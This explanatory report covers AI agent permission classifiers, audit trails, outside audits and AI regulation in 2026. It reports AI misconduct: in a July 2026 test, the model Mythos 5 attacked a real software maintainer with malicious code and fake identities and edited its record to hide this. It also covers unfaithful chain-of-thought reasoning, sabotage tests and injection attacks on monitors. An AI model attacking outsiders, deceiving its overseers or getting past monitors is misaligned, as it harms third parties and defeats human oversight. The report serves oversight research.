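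Outside testers have also attacked auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent in this test.

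### Misses and false alarms in 10,000 actions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the classifier's full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of a separate set of dangerous actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the real actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones.

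If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the full pipeline misses about 1.7 of them and wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The first stage alone would miss about 0.7 and wrongly block about 850. Adding the second stage therefore lets through about one more dangerous action and avoids about 810 false alarms.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on what happens after an action is blocked. If every block went to a person for review, the first stage alone would produce about 860 prompts, of which roughly nine would involve real dangers. A reviewer who finds one real danger in ninety prompts is likely to stop checking. The full pipeline would produce about 48 prompts, and one in six would concern a dangerous action. A person might well read those, and could then catch more dangerous actions than they would have among the 860.

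The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. It said in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

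### A far higher miss rate on ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 gave a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran Claude Code in auto mode on 128 requests designed to leave the limits of the task unclear. In one, the user tells the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a numbered ticket, on a system that also holds similarly named jobs the user did not mean. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

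More than a third of the 253 actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Even on the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% without permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests covered different kinds of work. Anthropic's dangerous actions came from ordinary sessions in which the agent had overstepped by accident. In the stress test, permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side, so a correct decision depended on exactly which jobs the user meant. The classifier often lacked that information because it does not receive what the agent has looked up.

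Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses fits this explanation. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. So a miss rate applies to one classifier on one set of actions, and neither 17% nor 81% would carry over to another organisation. A hospital whose staff tell the appointment agent to "clear out the old bookings" should test it on requests that vague.

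The stress test covered only four kinds of artificial maintenance task, with one agent model and one run per request. It relied on another model to label actions as unauthorised, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also found a modest benefit from auto mode. In 682 tasks where doing what the user asked could cause harm, the agent caused harm in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. Their agent and classifier ran on other companies' models, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

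The same researchers tried giving the reviewing model better evidence. Their system first runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access and reports what changed. The reviewing model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The method works only for effects that the software can contain and reverse, so it could not take back a sent email.

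### When a prompt is a working control

In one study, people who approved an agent's actions one by one blocked overreach at least as well as an automatic reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Some participants approved each action themselves, some had a model review the actions (the reviewer was not Anthropic's), and others set standing rules in advance. Compared with standing rules, approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach, and model review blocked 14.5 points more.

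Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that people check more carefully when they have few decisions to make and often find a reason to refuse.

But fewer prompts alone are not enough. The standing rules in Yan's study cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet the group using them blocked the least overreach. These participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They often agreed when the agent asked, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

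Several companies now want people to review only the decisions that need human attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

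Requiring a person to approve every action can therefore be an effective control in some organisations and only a formality in others. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Claude Code sessions still start with manual approval by default. Whether that protects patients better than auto mode depends on how many prompts staff face and how carefully they read them.

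The hospital could spare its clerk two hundred prompts a shift by having ordinary software remove the exact duplicates. If she sees only the few deletions that would cancel a future appointment, with the patient's name and the reason for the visit, she has a fair chance of catching a mistake. The hospital can measure that chance by occasionally planting a fake request to delete a needed scan booking and counting how often clerks refuse it.

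## What logs and audit trails can and cannot show

Suppose a patient phones the hospital in June about a follow-up scan she expected in May, and the booking is gone. Staff want to know what happened to it, who authorised the change and why the AI agent made it. An audit trail is a record of what a system received, did and was permitted to do, kept so that others can check it. A good audit trail shows what happened and usually who authorised it, but it helps much less in explaining why the agent made the change.

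### What the record has to contain

To reconstruct one wrong deletion, the hospital needs at least these seven things. Tool calls are the commands an agent sends to other software.

| What to record | Example | What staff can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and settings in use that day | Whether a later update has already changed the behaviour |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions and a clerk's request to "clear out the old bookings" | Whether the agent misread the request or followed it |
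| Inputs | The two patient records the agent compared | Whether it was working from wrong data |
| Tool calls | The delete command, with the booking number and time | What the agent tried to do |
| Permissions | The agent's account could delete future bookings | Whether a hard limit should have stopped it |
| Approvals | Which clerk allowed the deletion, and what the prompt showed her | Who agreed, and to what |
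| Effects | The database's own entry that it erased one booking | Whether the command worked, and what to restore |

An audit trail should take its record of what an agent changed from the database, because the agent's own report can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrote that its deletion could not be undone, when it could. The trail also has to separate what the agent's login permitted from what someone authorised. The login may have allowed the agent to delete future bookings although nobody asked it to. An approval entry proves that a clerk clicked "allow", but it cannot show whether she read the prompt.

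Storing the inputs means keeping a second copy of patients' data that the hospital must protect. But recording too little can make an accident hard to explain. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its flight data recorder stored only five measurements, and none of them showed how the rudder had moved. The US National Transportation Safety Board could not establish the cause in its 1992 report. The board concluded that the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way from the pilots' command only after another fatal 737 crash in 1994 and a 1996 flight whose pilots regained control. In 1997 US regulators ordered that recorders on newly built airliners store up to 88 measurements.

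### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An audit trail is worth little if the agent, or an embarrassed employee, can quietly rewrite it. One defence is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The software gives each log entry *e*ᵢ a code *h*ᵢ, computed from that entry and the code before it:

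*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, *h*₀. Here is a log with three entries, using invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 09:02, clerk asks agent to remove duplicate bookings | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *e*₁) = 4f2 |
| *e*₂ | 09:03, agent sends command to delete booking 5521 | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂) = 9b7 |
| *e*₃ | 09:03, database erases booking 5521 | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃) = c10 |

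Suppose someone later changes the booking number in *e*₂. Recomputing the code gives, say, 2d8 where the log has 9b7, which reveals the change. The forger could also replace the stored code, but *h*₃ depends on *h*₂ and would no longer match. The forger would then have to replace every later code too, which a computer can do in moments. The chain therefore reveals careful forgery only if someone else already holds one of the later codes. If the hospital sends the latest code to an outside auditor every night, the auditor can recompute the chain and see that it no longer produces c10.

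A hash chain cannot detect an event that the software never recorded. If the agent deletes a booking through a connection that the logging software doesn't watch, the three entries above still pass the check. The check also passes if an entry was false when the software wrote it, or if the log's owner cut off the newest entries before sending out the nightly code. Catching these problems requires a second source, such as the previous day's copy of the database to compare with the current one. The chain also doesn't make anyone hand over the whole log. An organisation can hold a complete record and give regulators an incomplete account, as the driverless-car company Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

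### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

If staff ask the agent why it deleted the booking, the model will compose a fluent explanation after the fact, which may not match what led to the deletion. The chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts, is better evidence, though researchers have found that it often leaves out factors that influenced the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.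 Claude's incomplete accounts also tended to be longer than its complete ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Those models are old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this.

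### The July 2026 incident and its replay

Three months later, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave investigators an unusual chance to check a model's explanation against its behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

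In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

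The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Nothing had been checking the runs for this kind of behaviour as they happened. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes of the alert and stopped all the runs within an hour. The record was still essential afterwards. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone relying on the public pages alone might have been misled.

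During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, telling the model clearly who was real should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded run to test this.

The investigators used the software that condenses long sessions to summarise the run, stopping just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another model simulated the responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing it did reached the real internet.

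With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it carried on with the task with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where preparing an attack counted as continuing it. Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The extra facts changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, which is strong evidence that it didn't attack because of an honest mistake. This is also a reason not to rely on better briefing to prevent attacks. Even the explicit prohibition failed in about one run in eight, although a model may give less weight to a summary than to an instruction from its user.

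The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. In some answers, Mythos 5 took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks. A replay can rule out some explanations, but it could not confirm this one, and the investigators had no access to details of the training.

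The investigators also ran 100 other simulated scenarios to check whether the original run was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. The later Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver such code in only 0.3% of runs. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

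Bad reasoning in a log can also mislead the software that reads it. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This supports Anthropic's decision to show the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode the agent's commands but not its explanations.

### From a record to a safer design

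A log makes a system safer when someone reads it, finds the cause of a problem and changes the design. This process is best established in aviation, where international rules require an investigation after a serious accident. Investigators must aim only to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others.

The 2008 Airbus A330 accident, mentioned earlier, shows the steps. The aircraft twice pitched sharply downwards over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The flight data recorder had captured brief false spikes in the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau used this data to find that the flight-control software could accept a false value if two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus redesigned that part of the software. The investigators never found out why the faulty unit produced the spikes, but Airbus could fix the software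 without knowing.

AISI took similar steps in 2026. It reviewed all 122 runs and found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. Correcting the prompt would not have been enough, because in some runs agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. AISI therefore began restricting internet access more finely, building monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that each task can be solved as intended. The first two measures would help whatever the model's reasons for overstepping. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

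The volume of records makes them hard to review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a group of transcripts. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

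Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many such incidents the search would miss. Claude may also share blind spots with the other Claude models whose conduct it was reviewing.

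### What European law requires, and when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so the providers of most other high-risk systems must decide which events to log.

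Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. None of these provisions requires a hash chain or any other tamper-evident storage.

The 2026 amendments postponed the logging duties, among others. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first duties were due to apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

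*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, so providers still had no harmonised standard that defined adequate logging.

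Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 111, which generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

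The hospital's appointment agent may not fall under these rules, because Annex III covers systems that prioritise emergency patients, and an agent that only manages routine bookings is probably not high-risk. Even if the rules did apply, the six-month minimum would be too short. A scan may be due a year after the doctor orders it, so the deletion of its booking in January could go unnoticed until the following January. Anthropic's January incident took more than six months to come to light. The hospital should keep each log at least until the last appointment in it has passed and patients have had enough time to ask what happened.

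## When outside audits change behaviour and when they only certify it

Even if the hospital keeps good logs of what its appointment agent does, someone has to examine them. The vendor could hire an auditor to confirm that it has a procedure for reviewing deletions. Or the hospital could choose its own auditor, hand over the logs and the nightly database copies, and ask how many patients lost an appointment. Both audits would produce a report, but only the second could show that the agent is doing harm.

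An audit's value depends largely on four things. The first is who chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The second is access, since auditors can't report a problem in records they never saw. The third is whether they examine procedures or results. An audit of procedures, like the one by the German testing company TÜV SÜD at the driverless-car company Waymo, can show that an organisation has a sensible process, but not how often the process fails. The fourth is who decides what the public may read, because a company with that power can publish only the good reports.

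### Factories that hired their own auditors

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tried to remove this conflict of interest.

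The researchers randomly chose 233 of the experiment's 473 plants for new rules and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the new rules, each plant got an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors missed most violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. They systematically reported emissions just below the limit, although the true level was typically higher.

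Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked at plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came mostly from the auditors' incentives.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varied between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could order a plant to close. Honest reports might have achieved much less without that power.

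The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. But simple arithmetic suggests that the repeat measurements mattered. Suppose staff repeat one reading in five, chosen at random. An auditor who files one false reading will probably get away with it, but if an auditor files ten, the chance that staff repeat none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A regulator can therefore catch habitual dishonesty without redoing most of the work. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors part of its rules.

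### Random inspections in California

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection. Comparing injuries before and after an inspection therefore makes inspections look more effective than they are.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not picked. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

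Levine (2012) also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the researchers had found no discernible effect on firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

The fall in compensation costs suggests that serious injuries became rarer or less severe. Employers may have learned to hide injuries after an inspection, but the easiest to hide are minor ones, and hiding those would save little in compensation.

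California's inspectors worked for the government, saw the workplace itself and could impose penalties. The study does not show which of these made the difference, or whether inspecting AI systems would work as well. A guard that an employer fits to a saw after an inspection usually stays there, but an AI vendor may replace an inspected model within a few months.

### When manufacturers check their own work

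The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's own engineers know the design best. But the manufacturer pays these employees and controls their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

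The US Transportation Department's inspector general later traced how the checking had shifted to Boeing. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit early in the programme, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. During development, Boeing also raised the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA staff did not learn how much it had changed.

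In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee later disclosed, 39% of the unit's employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation made it easier for the FAA to miss the change to MCAS, because fewer of its own people followed the design closely. But delegation was not the only cause. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and its own engineers might also have approved MCAS if they had worked from the same incomplete information. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with them.

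The EU's AI Act leaves even more of the checking to the company. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including education and hiring, providers assess their own systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the law's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, and no outside body has to examine the software first.

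The Act is stricter about biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, and requires an outside body to take part in assessing them unless the provider follows recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's usual assessment, which often involves an outside body too.

Self-assessment has practical advantages. Few outside bodies know how to assess AI, and waiting for their approval would delay good products as well as bad ones. The provider is also legally responsible for its declaration, and national authorities can demand documents and impose fines later. But this will deter a careless provider only if the authorities find false declarations reasonably often once the postponed duties start.

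### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires bias audits of software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and it relies on an agency to enforce the rule. The requirement, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

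New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have a recent audit by an independent auditor, whom the employer or the vendor hires. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The audit therefore measures results, but it doesn't test whether the tool disadvantages disabled or older applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

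*Null Compliance* reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases from violations. Employers with bad audit results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

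The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases that the agency had missed. The Comptroller's review resembled the repeat measurements at Gujarat's factories, except that it checked the enforcer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the agency's compliance reviews and its handling of complaints.

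Handling complaints better would probably not be enough. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone whether an auditor tested it, so she has little basis for a complaint. The Comptroller also found that the agency did little to look for violations itself. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

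### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators of frontier AI usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI says it has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception and offensive cyber skills.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss too much. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees. It stands to gain from this, since it has been working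 towards that role. But the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute supports its point about controls, because testing the model alone could not have revealed that nothing was checking the runs as they happened.

Anthropic began giving a team from the nonprofit METR this kind of access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require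 them to redact certain sensitive findings.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In 2026, outside testing of OpenAI's internal monitoring led the company to extend that monitoring to more of its systems.

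Some outside evaluators are paid by the companies they evaluate, and others are not. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. Anthropic will also have the consulting firm Accenture evaluate it, and will pay for that work, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

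Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. A pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, although plants there also lost the power to choose their auditor.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed parts of them. Much of this work concerns AI models that help with AI research. If they speed up progress a great deal, new models could become dangerous before anyone has prepared safeguards.

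In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the weak argument, which might have failed for a more capable model.

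METR disagreed more seriously with the next report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

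METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the report understated the acceleration. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was close to its central estimate, so the main problem was that it left out the uncertainty. Only someone who had read the private version could have noticed the omission.

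METR also estimated the acceleration itself. Between August and October, Anthropic showed it internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR did not test the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

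Readers can check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is much better than silent removal. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

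The formal terms of a review don't always predict how much a company will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms, which let Anthropic veto the entire review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. This may be because the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so their review contained less that Anthropic wanted to protect. Even an unused veto can influence what reviewers write if they know about it. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions.

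### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, such conflicts would probably force METR to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Banks cannot remove the supervisors whom regulators place in them, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

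METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. A friendly reviewer would have had little reason to report a miscounted survey answer or that Anthropic had understated an important number. The objection about authority remains, because METR can keep publishing such findings only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is much to audit yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and an instrument that measured emissions, so someone else could repeat a reading and show that it was false. An evaluator who judges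 a model's risk to be "low" has nothing comparable. Cotra concludes that companies should publish more of the underlying evidence so that outsiders can develop standards. The heavy redactions in November make that harder.

Some audits are useful even without agreed standards for measuring catastrophic risk. An evaluator can already check whether a public report matches the private one, whether a survey count is correct, or whether a monitor covers every system the company says it covers.

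### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised outside checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December.

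*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

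The companies choose their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. None of the deadlines covers what the auditors may see or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but Gujarat's experience suggests that her question is a good one.

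The companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with their auditors. They must hire them a month before the internal standards are due, and Stan reports that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

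## How a safety case is built and how regulators judge it

An outside auditor can check a company's claims about its system only if those claims are definite, and Ajeya Cotra complained that AI companies rarely make definite claims. Companies in several hazardous British industries must make them in a safety case, and a regulator decides whether the case is good enough.

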